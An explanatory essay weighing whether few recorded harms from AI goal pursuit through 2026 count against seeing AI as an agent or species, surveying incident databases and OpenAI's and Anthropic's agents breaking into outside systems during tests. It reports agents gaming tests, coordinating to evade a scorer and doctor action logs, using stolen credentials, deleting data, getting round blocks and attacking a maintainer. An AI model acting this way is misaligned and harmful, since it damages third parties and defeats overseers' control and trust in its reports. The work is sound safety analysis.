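# Does the scarcity of harms from AI systems' own goal pursuit through 2026 count against seeing AI as an agent or a new species?

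## What are the mind-like framings, and how could missing incidents count against them?

People who write about artificial intelligence (AI) disagree about what an advanced AI system is. Some describe it as an agent, something that has goals and works towards them, and a few call it a new creature or species. Others describe it as a very powerful tool, like electricity or the internet. The choice matters for policy because a government that expects a rival species will write different laws from one that expects new machinery. It also seems easy to check which view is right. If AI systems pursue goals of their own, that pursuit should have hurt somebody by now, and until the summer of 2026 hardly anyone could name a case.

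The agent framing and the new-species framing are the mind-like framings, because both treat AI as something that has and pursues goals. The rival framing is the normal-technology framing.

### Tool, agent, creature

*AI as Normal Technology*, an essay by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor that the Knight First Amendment Institute published in April 2025, is the fullest statement of the tool view. They call AI "a tool that we can and should remain in control of", and they mean this as a description of current systems, a forecast and advice. They still expect effects on the scale of electrification, spread over decades, and they accept that AI capabilities will probably go on rising indefinitely. But they don't think capability by itself gives a system power, because a system can do only as much damage as its access allows, people decide on that access, and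 a company doesn't hand consequential decisions to a system that has botched trivial ones.

On this view, we should expect AI to cause the kinds of harm that other technologies have caused. Accidents will happen, some of them at firms that cut corners to beat a rival, and people will use AI to attack other people. AI will also do slow social damage, such as eliminating jobs and concentrating power in a few hands. Narayanan and Kapoor discuss misalignment, in which an AI system acts against the intent of its developer or user, but they call its catastrophic form speculative. They call a risk speculative when nobody knows whether the true risk is above zero and further research could find out, as astronomers can with an asteroid that may be on course for the Earth.

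*The Problem* (2025), an essay from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), is a compact source for the agent framing. MIRI has spent two decades studying how to give AI systems the right goals. Rob Bensinger wrote most of the essay, and Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, whose book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* came out the same year, reviewed it. The essay says a system shows goal-oriented behaviour if it persistently changes the world in ways that lead to a specific long-term outcome, even if it has no desires or feelings. Its example is the chess program Stockfish, which plays to win, never goes easy on an opponent, and finds another plan when one is blocked.

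MIRI then argues that a system able to finish long, complicated tasks must be persistent and good at getting round obstacles, because such tasks throw up obstacles that nobody foresaw. People who interfere with the task are also obstacles, as are attempts to retrain the system or switch it off. Money, computing power and influence help with nearly any goal. So, on this argument, a capable enough system whose goal differs from what its makers wanted will tend to resist correction and gather resources, and in the extreme case it will get rid of people who might stop it. MIRI makes this case about superintelligence, meaning AI that substantially surpasses humans in every capacity. It predicts that the first weaker systems to try deceiving their evaluators will be bad at it, and that some observers will wrongly conclude that the behaviour is harmless.

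Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) present a similar idea in *AI 2027*, a story about an invented company, OpenBrain, and its successive models. One model flatters its users and covers up its failures but does not work against the company. Its successor does, by holding back on the safety research that might expose it. It does not try to break out of its data centre, because it has more to gain by staying trusted. Someone who took this scenario as a guide would look for doctored results and quiet sabotage inside an AI developer, and would not be surprised to see no sign of trouble outside.

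The word "creature" comes from Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI developer Anthropic. In a talk printed in *Import AI 431*, Clark (2025) compared the public to a child who sees shapes in a dark bedroom, turns on the light and finds a pile of clothes on a chair. With AI, Clark said, we turn on the light and find "a real and mysterious creature, not a simple and predictable machine". He added that his argument doesn't depend on whether AI systems are sentient. He reported from his own experience that systems develop more complicated goals as they get smarter, and behave strangely when those goals don't quite match people's wishes.

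Calling AI a species claims more than calling it a creature, because a species also multiplies, persists and competes for what it needs. The other two texts are better sources for that claim. According to MIRI, a superintelligence need not be malicious to be deadly; it need only behave like "a new intelligent species that is indifferent to human life". In the scenario by Kokotajlo and colleagues, a single copy of the scheming model does not care whether someone shuts it down, but the collective of copies tries to preserve itself and extend its influence, much as a human organisation does. The new-species framing therefore implies more specific harms than the agent framing: copies running without authorisation, resistance to shutdown, and competition for computing power. Clark did not claim that any of this had begun. He did raise the prospect of AI systems thinking, independently of people,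 about how they might want to be designed, which he said they did not yet do but he could not rule out for the future.

The two camps often draw different conclusions from the same facts. In 2016 OpenAI trained a program to play a boat-racing video game and rewarded it for points. The program learned to score by circling through the same targets forever, crashing and catching fire as it went, and it never finished the race. This is reward hacking, which means getting a high score without doing the task the score was meant to measure. Clark uses the story to illustrate what lies ahead, and sees no difference in principle between the boat and a language model trained on a muddled reward. Narayanan and Kapoor, in their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, use it to illustrate a known weakness of one training method. They think agents built that way will be more ineffective than dangerous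 outside the game. The camps disagree about what the same fault leads to when a more capable system acts in the world, so a record of real harms looks like a promising way to decide between them.

### Which harms would count

The question concerns only autonomous-goal harms, which are real harms that an AI system starts by pursuing an objective through actions no person asked for or approved. Harms that occur only in a test or simulation don't count as real. Most harm that involves AI falls outside this class. When a criminal has a chatbot write phishing emails, the goal is the criminal's. Narayanan and Kapoor describe a hospital tool that missed two thirds of the sepsis cases it was supposed to flag, which is a serious failure, but the tool was not pursuing a goal.

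Such harms come in two grades, and much of the later argument depends on the difference between them. The milder grade is unauthorised means, where the system pursues the task it was given but takes steps its users or developers did not permit. In Narayanan and Kapoor's example, a robot told to fetch paperclips from the shop as quickly as possible ignores traffic laws or steals the paperclips.

In the more serious grade, the system pursues an unassigned goal, one that nobody gave it and that its task does not require. Suppose the robot brings back the paperclips, properly paid for, then goes out again at night to rent a garage and fill it with spare batteries for itself, which even the most literal reading of its errand would not explain.

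Some behaviour looks like the graver grade, pursuit of an unassigned goal, but belongs to the milder one, use of unauthorised means. If the robot disables its own off switch so that nobody can interrupt the trip to the shop, it may seem to want to stay alive, but it disabled the switch to complete the errand. This matters because MIRI argues that an ordinary assigned task can give a system reason to avoid shutdown and collect resources. On the agent framing, then, alarming conduct could occur without any unassigned goal.

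A thieving robot is consistent with the normal-technology framing. Narayanan and Kapoor say it would face "immediate shutdown and redesign", as any faulty product would. They would find the garage full of batteries much harder to explain. A tool can do its job badly or dangerously, but it is hard to see how a mere tool could choose a job for itself.

### The argument from missing incidents

Laid out in steps, the case against the mind-like framings is short.

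1. If advanced AI systems are agents with goals, or something like a new species, then their pursuit of those goals should by now have caused real harm.
2. Almost no harm of that kind has occurred.
3. So the agent framing and the new-species framing lose support.

Someone making this argument needs to claim only that a few years with few incidents should make a reasonable person less confident in the framings, not that those years refute them.

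El Louadi (2025) makes a version of this argument in *Humanity in the Age of AI*. The manuscript, by a management scholar at the University of Tunis, was still under review when he circulated it in November 2025, so it deserves less weight than a refereed paper. He separates observable AI risks, such as lost jobs, biased systems and concentrated power, from speculative ones, such as a misaligned superintelligence, whose current impact he lists as "None observed". He acknowledges the common objection that absence of evidence is not evidence of absence, but argues that the continued absence, sixty years after the mathematician I. J. Good first described machines that improve themselves without limit, requires "a Bayesian update toward skepticism of near-term existential catastrophe".

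He is arguing there against near-term catastrophe, which is separate from the agent framing. A person could think that AI systems are agents with slightly wrong goals and still expect no catastrophe this decade. Elsewhere in the paper he does deny that current systems have any autonomous agency. But he never gives a numerical probability for the missing events, so we can't calculate how large a Bayesian update their absence warrants.

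Narayanan and Kapoor do not make the same argument. They base their case for the tool view on how organisations adopt technology and on the many ways people can control machines, and they are openly doubtful about counting incidents. The AI Incident Database, the best-known public list, draws on news reports, so it inherits the biases of the process that turns events into news, as they point out in their Knight First Amendment Institute essay. They also hold that AI risk has no useful reference class, meaning a set of similar past events from which to work out a rate. A tally of harms so far would be an attempt to build one. They come closest to the argument in a follow-up, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), where they observe that some widely predicted risks, such as the use of AI to manipulate elections, "have not materialized", but this concerns misuse by people.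 In the same piece, they name self-improving AI, but not incidents, as something that would make their thesis more likely to be wrong.

### When an absence is evidence

The more reason we had to expect something, the more its absence proves. For example, suppose a couple wonder whether mice are living in their attic, and at first they think it as likely as not. They can search the attic thoroughly or look through the hatch for ten seconds. Either way, they may or may not find droppings, and any they find might be old ones from mice that are long gone. The percentages below are invented.

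| | Chance of finding droppings if there are mice | Chance if there are none | Ratio if they find nothing | Ratio if they find droppings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thorough search | 80% | 10% | 20/90, about 0.22 | 80/10 = 8 |
| Ten-second look | 10% | 2% | 90/98, about 0.92 | 10/2 = 5 |

The last two columns give the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of an observation under one view divided by its probability under the rival view. Multiplying the prior odds by this ratio gives the updated odds. The couple began with even odds that they had mice. If a thorough search turns up nothing, the odds of mice fall to 0.22 to 1, a probability of about 18 per cent. If a ten-second look turns up nothing, the probability falls only to about 48 per cent, because they would probably have seen nothing even if there were mice.

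The absence of recorded harms from AI systems' own goal pursuit counts against the agent framing only if that framing made such a record more likely than the normal-technology framing did. Let p be the probability that these harms would be on record by now if the agent framing is right, and q the same probability if the normal-technology framing is right. The likelihood ratio of an empty record under the agent framing to one under the normal-technology framing is (1 − p)/(1 − q). It is below 1 only if p is larger than q, and far below 1 only if p is close to 1.

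The last column of the table shows that the ten-second look is quite informative when it finds droppings, even though it is nearly worthless when it finds nothing. Finding droppings is unlikely either way, but it is five times as likely with mice as without. So a defender of the agent framing can consistently say that the quiet years meant little and that a real incident would mean a lot. But this position requires p to be higher than q. If they were equal, both ratios would be 1, and neither the quiet years nor a real incident would be evidence either way.

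Under this rule, El Louadi's update looks smaller than he suggests. He puts superintelligence misalignment five to ten or more years away in his table. If so, both believers and doubters should have expected to see none in 2025, and the ratio for "None observed" is close to 1. The sixty years also add little evidence, because for most of that time no computer could have carried out a plan against anybody.

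El Louadi anticipates the objection that the systems have not been capable enough yet. He answers that AI performance has improved smoothly as computing power grew, with no sudden jump that would mark a threshold. But smooth growth can still cross a threshold, just as a child who grows steadily can one day reach the top shelf. El Louadi also concedes that data up to 2025 cannot rule out a later acceleration.

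Incidents might not be able to count as evidence on this question at all. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) reviewed 81 peer-reviewed papers on existential risk from AI, gathered in September 2024. They found that human-like pictures of AI prevail in this literature, and they judged that the futures it describes can be neither proven nor disproven, only ranked as more or less plausible. That seems right for the most extreme predictions, since no count of harms in 2026 could show whether a superintelligence would one day wipe people out. But a likelihood ratio doesn't require proof, only two views that give different odds to something observable, and the claim that AI systems pursue goals their makers did not intend can be tested this way. The incident record is therefore better evidence about the agent framing than about the catastrophe, which is roughly the reverse of how El Louadi uses it.

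Everything then hangs on the size of p, and four replies to the argument are in effect reasons to think it was small.

- The capability-threshold reply is that the framings concern systems more able than those in use so far; MIRI writes that many of the problems relevant to superintelligence do not naturally appear at lower levels of capability.
- The timing reply is that proponents had put the serious harms later than 2026, as AI 2027 does with its scheming model.
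- The detection reply is that harms may have happened without anyone noticing them, or without anyone who noticed making them public.
- The oversight reply is that people stopped the systems first, by limiting their access, checking their actions or switching them off.

The replies are stronger in combination. Suppose that a harm reaches the public record only if the system is able to cause it, nobody stops it in time, and somebody notices and reports it. If each condition has an even chance, independent of the others, p is one in eight. An empty record would then have a likelihood ratio of seven eighths even against a rival view that ruled out such harms completely, which would lower a belief held at 50 per cent to about 47. The even chances are arbitrary. If each condition is instead nine tenths likely, p is about 73 per cent, and an empty record would lower the belief much more.

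Almost no such harm was known until July 2026, when it emerged that AI developers' own agents had broken into outside organisations. Since then, the ratio in the other column of the attic table has also mattered. Here, that ratio is how many times more likely such break-ins were if AI systems are agents than if they are tools that people had failed to control.

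## How many harms had AI systems' own goal pursuit been recorded as causing?

The recorded number ranges from roughly zero to more than 1,600, depending on what counts as a harm from an AI system's own goal pursuit. The high figure covers cases in which an AI system did something its user didn't want and somebody posted the evidence online. Most of these did little damage. The low figure covers only serious harms in which a system clearly pursued a goal that nobody had given it. So whether the argument's second premise, that almost no such harm has occurred, is true depends on which cases are counted. Some of the counts below include the break-ins by developers' own agents, but assessing those takes more detail than a count provides.

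### The general databases

The AI Incident Database added 148 entries between May and July 2026, and *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026) sorts them into ten themes. About half concern people using AI to deceive, impersonate or humiliate others: 27 entries on scams, 25 on political influence operations, and 24 on sexual deepfakes and other synthetic media. Another 19 concern faulty documents, such as court filings that cite invented cases, and 18 concern robots, vehicles and other machines. The rest include chatbots that allegedly helped plan attacks, wrongful arrests after facial-recognition errors, and disputes over AI-assisted layoffs.

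One theme, with 11 entries, covers cybersecurity and AI agents, systems that use software to carry out tasks for someone instead of only answering questions. Even here, people initiated most of the incidents. One person used a message in Morse code to get a trading bot to hand over $200,000 in tokens, and another hid instructions to an AI system in a petition to a Brazilian labour court. Going by their titles, three of the 11 entries describe something an AI system did unasked. An agent tried to delete the emails of Summer Yue, an alignment director at Meta, although she kept telling it to stop. OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test. In a test at Anthropic, a Claude model posted on public websites details of how to get out of its closed test environment. A fourth entry, in which an internal agent at Meta gave advice that exposed sensitive data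 to the wrong employees, is arguable. That makes three or four entries out of 148, or 2 to 3 per cent, and of the three clearer ones only the email case arose in everyday use.

Such cases could make up a larger share of actual incidents than of the database. Atherton warns against reading the groupings as frequencies, because they partly reflect what he chose to research. At least 15 of the new entries concern Kosovo, for example, because reports of manipulated media around an election there led him to work backwards through the local press. He also notes that several agent cases from late July missed the cutoff. The AI Incident Database's running list, *AI agent systems*, has since grown quickly. It includes reports that an OpenAI agent deleted most of the files in a startup founder's home directory, that Anthropic's Claude Code deleted about 48,000 live project files while repairing some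 software, and that an Anthropic agent sent the Philadelphia police a made-up homicide tip. A Meta agent reportedly gave out a seller's home address in Toronto and arranged a pickup the seller wasn't expecting. Repeating the exercise on the autumn entries would probably give a higher share.

The database also includes an incident in which a Waymo robotaxi drove onto light-rail tracks in Phoenix, which nobody had asked it to do. But the car was doing its assigned job badly, not getting around a restriction. Such cases are errors, and they belong below both grades of autonomous-goal harm. Much of what follows depends on distinguishing errors from those two grades.

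The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a far larger monitor that automatically collects incidents from news coverage. It had recorded about 18,700 incidents and hazards by autumn 2026, but that total is almost useless for this question. In an entry on a lawsuit over the effect of Meta's social media platforms on teenagers' mental health, the monitor tags the recommendation software as highly autonomous, with no human in the loop, so a search for autonomous systems would return many feeds and rankings. The monitor also undercounts in places, since *Record Surge in AI Loss of Control Incidents Raises Safety Concerns* (2026) is one entry but covers more than 300 separate cases.

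MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) has a risk category for AI pursuing its own goals in conflict with human ones. But the tracker uses language models to sort entries from the AI Incident Database, so it can't contain a case the database lacks. The models also have to infer an agent's goals from news reports, and those goals are hard to determine even for people who have the full transcript.

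### Reports from users

*Scheming in the wild* (Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs, 2026) looked for cases that newspapers don't report. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, carried out the study with funding from the UK government's AI Security Institute. The researchers collected 3.39 million posts from X, dated 12 October 2025 to 12 March 2026, that mentioned AI alongside words suggesting deceit or shock and contained either an image or a link to a chat. They used a cheap language model to narrow these to 183,420, then a stronger one, Claude Opus 4.6, to read the screenshots and score each remaining post from 0 to 9 for how strong and credible the evidence was. They kept the 895 posts that scored 5 or more and merged duplicates, which left 698 incidents.

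They call these scheming-related incidents. They define scheming as the covert pursuit of misaligned goals, but an incident counts as scheming-related if it involves either concealment or misalignment, and a single action against the user's wishes is enough.

| Score | What the rubric asks for | Incidents |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | Clear evidence, with scheming-related behaviour likelier than a mundane explanation, but partial, minor or of doubtful credibility | 516 |
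| 6 | Strong and credible evidence of something limited, such as one unexpected action | 152 |
| 7 | Verifiable evidence of misalignment over several steps or of notable concealment, clearly not an error | 29 |
| 8 | As for 7, but more severe, more strategic, or both misaligned and covert | 1 |
| 9 | Unambiguous evidence of a serious case, both strategic and covert | 0 |

Nearly three quarters of the 698 incidents received the lowest qualifying score. Under the rubric, a mundane error can be confidently ruled out only at scores of 7 or higher, which leaves 30 incidents for a sceptic who wants to exclude such errors.

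To check Claude's scores, the researchers had two people rate 52 of the posts. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, Claude's agreement with the human consensus was 0.77, slightly better than the 0.70 between the two humans. This supports the scoring but doesn't show that the posts were accurate, since the humans saw the same screenshots as Claude, and a screenshot can be faked or leave out what the user typed earlier. The prompt did tell Claude to assume a mundane error when in doubt.

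Many of the incidents involve no measurable harm. One chatbot spent seven hours pretending to be a different company's model. Another invented review queues and ticket numbers over several months for a user submitting edits to an online encyclopedia. Shaffer Shane and colleagues found that the harm that did occur was mostly minor or easy to undo, with a few exceptions. Claude Code wiped a production system that held two and a half years of students' work. Google's coding tool Antigravity erased a user's whole drive when he asked it to clear a cache. Amazon's tool Kiro deleted and rebuilt a computing environment, causing a 13-hour outage.

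The researchers concede that such cases may come from incompetence. An agent can destroy somebody's photographs because it misread "clear the cache", without having any goal of its own. So in this collection, the incidents that did the most damage tend not to be the ones that give the most evidence of a goal. The worst losses look like mistakes, and the one incident that scored 8 was a nasty blog post.

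### Counts and rates

The study's best-known result is that the number of incidents it found per month rose 4.9-fold, from 65 in the first month to 319 in the last. Over the same period, posts that passed the first screening rose only 1.7-fold, and negative posts about AI in general rose 1.3-fold.

The centre now continues the count as the Loss of Control Observatory. According to Sina's *报告称2026年已记录1664起AI失控事件，7月环比增93.76%* (2026), a Chinese news report on the Observatory's August update, it recorded 158 incidents in June and 306 in July. July's count was nearly double June's, as press coverage said, but slightly below the 319 recorded in the month to 12 March. The count then reached 338 in the 30 days to 7 August, or 11.3 a day, slightly above the earlier peak of 10.5 a day in March. Overall, the count rose steeply over the winter, fell by about half after March and then recovered, so a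 graph that starts in June gives a very different impression from one that starts in March.

By 9 August the total was 1,664. Eastern Eye's *AI is lying, bypassing safeguards and ignoring instructions* and Sina's headline both give more than 1,600 as the figure for 2026 alone. But Sina's article gives only the running total, which may include cases from late 2025.

None of these numbers can show that AI systems misbehave more often than they used to, because nobody outside the developers knows how much people use the systems. As a hypothetical example, if agents carried out one million tasks in the study's first month and ten million in its last, the rate fell from 65 incidents per million tasks to about 32, even though the count rose almost fivefold. If use only doubled, the rate rose to about two and a half times its original level. Shaffer Shane and colleagues say they lack "denominator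 data", meaning the number of interactions in which a model could have schemed but didn't.

Comparing incidents with posts suggests that the rise wasn't only people talking more about AI, but it can't correct for a change in what people use AI for. Someone who asks a chatbot for recipes may post as often as someone who lets an agent run a server, but only the second can lose a database. Use was shifting towards agents during the study. OpenClaw, a free framework for running personal agents, came out in November 2025, and several models built for agent work followed. InternetUA's *Кількість випадків неконтрольованої поведінки штучного інтелекту подвоїлась за місяць* (2026) reports the Observatory's own caution that its statistics depend on how widespread the tools are and how willing people are to post about problems.

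Even without a rate, a few hundred credible cases would contradict the second premise of the argument from missing incidents, however many billions of harmless tasks there were. But a rate is needed to show that the systems are getting worse, or that a typical system behaves this way. Missed cases make both claims harder to assess, and most of the posts come from software developers on one social network.

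### METR's catalogue

METR, a research organisation that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, uses a narrower criterion in *Documented AI Agent Incidents*. It lists 44 incidents in which an agent took steps clearly against its user's intention. Eighteen come from METR's own capability tests, where it found more than 100 cheating solutions and kept the most interesting. Another 24 come from public documents, and METR believes most of these happened in real use. AI companies shared the remaining two anonymously. Of the public cases, 21 come from Anthropic's system cards, the safety documents it publishes with new models, and three from an OpenAI blog post. These counts probably depend more on which companies publish such material than on whose models behave worst.

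METR grades every incident on overreach, meaning how far the agent knowingly went beyond its intended scope, and on deception, meaning what it did to avoid detection or hide its actions. Each scale has four tiers, which METR defines by the oversight needed to catch or stop the agent. In the lowest tier, the agent stays within the bounds of its task. In higher tiers, it gets past routine security or monitoring, and in the highest, it resists people who are actively investigating it or trying to shut it down.

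The agent showed some of both in 25 of the 44 incidents. In five, it took steps that could have fooled the user even on a closer review. No agent effectively disabled a monitor or erased the evidence from its logs, so METR concludes that routine monitoring could have caught all the incidents. Some incidents were nearly as severe as the actions needed to start a minimal rogue deployment, METR's term for a set of AI agents running autonomously without human knowledge or permission. But the agents seemed far from able to keep one going against a determined effort to shut it down.

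Compared with the posts on X, this is better evidence that agents sometimes deliberately go against their users, but worse evidence about harm. An agent that cheats in a METR test and covers it up can score high on both scales without hurting anybody, so the 18 test cases don't meet the requirement of real harm. METR also relies mostly on public reporting, and warns that companies may have failed to notice or report much more severe incidents.

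The scales also don't measure what goal an agent was pursuing, only how far it strayed and how well it hid. An agent that conceals a shortcut to finish its assigned work can get the same two scores as an agent that conceals a project of its own. The scores therefore don't show how many of the 25 incidents with both overreach and deception involved an unassigned goal, and the number could be zero.

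### Three cases, graded

The first question in grading a case is whether the act helped with the system's job. If it did, and nobody permitted it, the system used unauthorised means. If it didn't, the next question is whether the system kept working towards some other end, which would be an unassigned goal. If there is no sign of one, the most likely explanation is error.

The gym case is the easiest. According to Eastern Eye, an Australian gym member's OpenClaw agent removed another member from the waiting list for a popular morning class, without its user's knowledge, so that its user got the place. The agent ran on Claude Opus 4.6 and reportedly exploited the gym's booking software, according to the AI Incident Database. It later apologised but couldn't put the other person back. This is almost a textbook case of unauthorised means, much like the robot that steals the paperclips. It caused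 real but minor harm, since the other member only missed a gym class.

PocketOS, a firm whose customers are car rental businesses, lost far more than the gym when an agent in the coding tool Cursor, also running Claude Opus 4.6, reportedly deleted its live production database. But deleting a client's live data helps with hardly any task a software company would set, and the deletion doesn't suggest that the agent was pursuing some other goal. On those facts, it was an error. The grade would rise to unauthorised means if the agent had ignored an instruction to leave live systems alone, or used credentials meant for something else. Agents do sometimes behave that way. In one incident collected by Shaffer Shane and colleagues, an AI system recognised that it was blocked from deleting files and found another way to delete them. Two deletions that do the same damage can therefore deserve different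 grades, and an entry in an incident database often lacks the detail needed to grade them.

The matplotlib case, the only incident to score 8, is harder. Matplotlib is a free, volunteer-maintained library for drawing charts, downloaded about 130 million times a month. An agent posting as "MJ Rathbun" offered a change to the code. When the maintainer Scott Shambaugh turned it down, the agent wrote and published a blog post that attacked him by name and accused him of gatekeeping and prejudice. The agent's owner later released its system prompt, the standing instructions it ran under, which did not explicitly ask for anything like this.

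Shaffer Shane and colleagues read the post as a manipulative attempt to get the code accepted, which makes it a case of unauthorised means. Shaming a gatekeeper is a familiar way to apply pressure. But the post could also have been retaliation, which would be an unassigned goal, since nobody told the agent to punish Shambaugh. Or the language model may simply have imitated the many aggrieved posts online by people whose contributions were rejected. The three readings predict different later behaviour. An agent that wanted the code merged should drop the matter once the maintainer accepts it, one that wanted revenge might carry on regardless, and an imitator would do whatever usually comes next in such stories. One blog post isn't enough to tell which reading is right. Unauthorised means is the simplest grade because it requires only the goal the agent already had, but the evidence for it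 rests partly on the word of the agent's owner, who had reason to look blameless.

### Looking for an unassigned goal

A few lesser-known incidents in *Scheming in the wild* come closer to an AI pursuing a goal that nobody gave it. In one, Claude edited a user's configuration file in a coding environment to remove adult content, without telling him. The edit didn't help with the task. However, developers train models to avoid such content, so the goal may have come from Anthropic.

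In another, an agent recommended a system design that kept it in the central role, then admitted to a "control bias" when the user confronted it. The admission is poor evidence that the agent made the recommendation to protect its position, because language models often agree with accusations.

Shaffer Shane and colleagues suggest a third candidate themselves. Coding assistants repeatedly pushed code to live systems after users had forbidden it, and the researchers wonder whether specialist models might have picked up an implicit goal of coding. If so, the models acquired a goal in training that nobody assigned, which is the kind of goal the agent framing leads us to expect. But a strong habit would produce the same behavior, and the researchers offer the idea only as a hypothesis to test.

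Some incidents resemble, on a very small scale, harms that the new-species framing implies, such as unauthorised copies and resistance to being cut off. An agent that had lost access to the chat service Discord took over another agent's account and kept posting. An agent called JARVIS set up and launched a second agent, VISION, without asking. But JARVIS made a helper because it had more tasks than it could handle, and the Discord agent was continuing what it had been doing before. Neither case shows a system that multiplies or persists for its own sake. MIRI's argument doesn't require that, since an ordinary task already gives a system enough reason to do either.

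The premise of the missing-incidents argument therefore holds only if a harm must meet a high bar to count. AI systems have caused harms by using unauthorised means, probably hundreds of times, though most of these harms are small and the evidence for many is one person's screenshot. The rows below overlap, so they can't be added together.

| What someone counts | Number | Source and period |
|---|---|---|
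| Any AI incident or hazard in the news | about 18,700 | OECD, total in autumn 2026 |
| Any new entry in the AI Incident Database | 148 | Atherton, May to July 2026 |
| New entries whose titles describe an act that an AI system took unasked | 3 or 4 | Atherton, May to July 2026 |
| User reports of misaligned or covert behaviour, scored 5 or more | 1,664 | Sina, running total to 9 August 2026 |
| The same, in the original study | 698 | Shaffer Shane and colleagues, October 2025 to March 2026 |
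| The same, with error clearly excluded (7 or more) | 30 | Shaffer Shane and colleagues, October 2025 to March 2026 |
| Agents going deliberately against a user's intention, tests included | 44 | METR, collected from early 2026 |
| The same, with both overreach and deception | 25 | METR, collected from early 2026 |
| The same, with steps that could fool a closer review | 5 | METR, collected from early 2026 |
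| Serious harm from a clearly unassigned goal | none established | All of the above, leaving aside the developers' break-ins |

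## Were the AI agents that broke into outside systems in 2026 pursuing goals of their own?

The agents were mostly not pursuing goals of their own. They were trying to pass tests that their developers had set, by means that nobody had permitted, so the break-ins belong to the milder grade of autonomous-goal harm. A few episodes during and around the break-ins are harder to classify, especially the willingness of OpenAI's agents to help one another to their own disadvantage. Some commentators think goals weren't involved at all. They attribute the break-ins to an accident in a complicated system or to careless engineering, or say that people are reading motives into machine-written text.

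### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack. In the test, ExploitGym, an agent must use a known flaw in a program to retrieve a "flag", a piece of data that proves it got in. The instructions prohibited any other route and warned that an agent taking one would fail. About 95 per cent of the agents that later caused trouble ran on a research model that OpenAI never planned to release, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which is publicly available. OpenAI had switched off the usual blocks on hacking to measure the most the models could do. It intended each agent to work alone in a sandbox, a sealed-off environment without open access to the internet.

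Two accounts from August 2026 cover what happened next. OpenAI published a technical report on the intrusion, while METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how the agents behaved and what they wrote as they worked. For the investigation, two METR staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI working with about 1,300 transcripts. They describe the agents as believing, wanting and deciding things. The story is hard to tell without those verbs, and commentators disagree about whether they are more than shorthand.

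The trouble began with impossible tasks. ExploitGym's creators estimate that in 30 to 40 per cent of cases the specified flaw cannot be used to break in, and OpenAI found that no model had solved 198 of the 898 tasks it used. Agents stuck on such a task looked for another way to pass. Some discovered that they could leave notes for each other in a shared store of software packages. Between 8 and 13 July, roughly 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files there. Of the tasks they discussed, 93 per cent were among the 198 unsolved ones.

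*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that within four hours the agents had a cheat that worked on every task. They had worked out how the test generated its flags and could have got full marks by submitting them. But they had read the research paper on ExploitGym and concluded that an automated scorer would review the record of their actions and fail any agent that had obtained its flag illegitimately. They spent days looking for ways to get past this check, which OpenAI was not running. They tried to swap their targets for easier ones, interfere with the scoring, and doctor the records of their actions. One agent with a large computing budget handed out hundreds of assignments to the others.

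Hugging Face hosts datasets as well as models, and the agents were looking there for records of earlier test runs that would show how the scorer worked. On 10 July one of them found working Hugging Face credentials that someone had left exposed on the internet. A day later the agents were inside the company's production systems. About 700 took part, including more than 90 per cent of the 533 agents that had been on the message board for at least four hours when the attack began. Most of the agents coordinating the attack stopped running early on 12 July, for reasons METR couldn't establish, and Hugging Face locked out the rest the next day.

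The agents did real harm, though less than the break-in might suggest. They ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, gained administrator-level access to parts of its infrastructure, took credentials, and copied four private code repositories and some other private data, including a file from a user's account. They also proposed a change to the company's code, which never reached its products. Scientific American's *The real danger in OpenAI’s Hugging Face hack* reported that Hugging Face found no evidence of changes to its public models. The company still had to contain what it believed was a serious attack by an unknown party, and it reported the attack to law enforcement, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. On the way to Hugging Face's systems, the agents had also used a stranger's account on one hosting service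 and a customer's server on another.

OpenAI was a victim too. The agents' traffic had already knocked out the shared package store on 4 July. On 19 July, agents running on a different unreleased model found keys that earlier agents had left behind, regained administrator access to the store, and took control of part of OpenAI's research computing. This set off the alert that led OpenAI to connect its own agents with the attack on Hugging Face.

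### Anthropic's three breaches

After OpenAI disclosed its incident, Anthropic searched 141,006 of its own cybersecurity test runs for anything similar. SC Media's *Anthropic Claude models compromised 3 companies during testing* reports that a model gained unauthorised access to an outside organisation's systems in six of those runs, four of which involved the same organisation. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) says three organisations were affected in all. Chan's *Anthropic discloses that Claude broke out of its cage* (2026) reports that two of them hadn't noticed the intrusions.

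The models were Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and an internal research model. Each was doing a capture-the-flag exercise, the same basic task as in ExploitGym, but here the test environments were connected to the open internet. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) attributes the connection to a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the firm running the tests with it. The OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026) dates the breaches to between April and July and treats them as a malfunction caused by the misconfigured environments.

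These six runs are much weaker evidence about goals than the Hugging Face attack. Suppose a model is told to break into a practice network and has a live connection that its testers don't know about. It may attack a real company because it mistakes the company for part of the exercise. If it recognised that the company was outside the exercise and carried on, the grade is unauthorised means. Such runs were also rare, about one in 23,500, although a single run is enough to damage somebody.

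### Chasing the pass mark

Scott Alexander, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, makes the case for goal pursuit in Astral Codex Ten's *The Hugging Face Incident*. He accepts that the AI was, in a sense, only doing what it was told, but replies that misalignment was always going to look like that. He compares it to the paperclip maximiser, a thought experiment in which an AI that is also following orders, to make paperclips, converts the whole world into them. Nate Soares of MIRI called the hack "GPT's first felony", according to the Foundation for American Innovation's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Are a Normal Accident* (2026).

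Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity professor at the University of Surrey, disagrees. "It was asked to do something, and it did it," he told Scientific American, though it cheated to do so. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the safety organisation Apollo Research, told the magazine that hacking another company was obviously not an acceptable way to do the task. He would call the conduct rogue without saying that the model had developed malicious goals of its own. Both think the agents were trying to achieve the result they had been assigned, but they differ over whether an agent is still obedient when it ignores the limits that came with the task.

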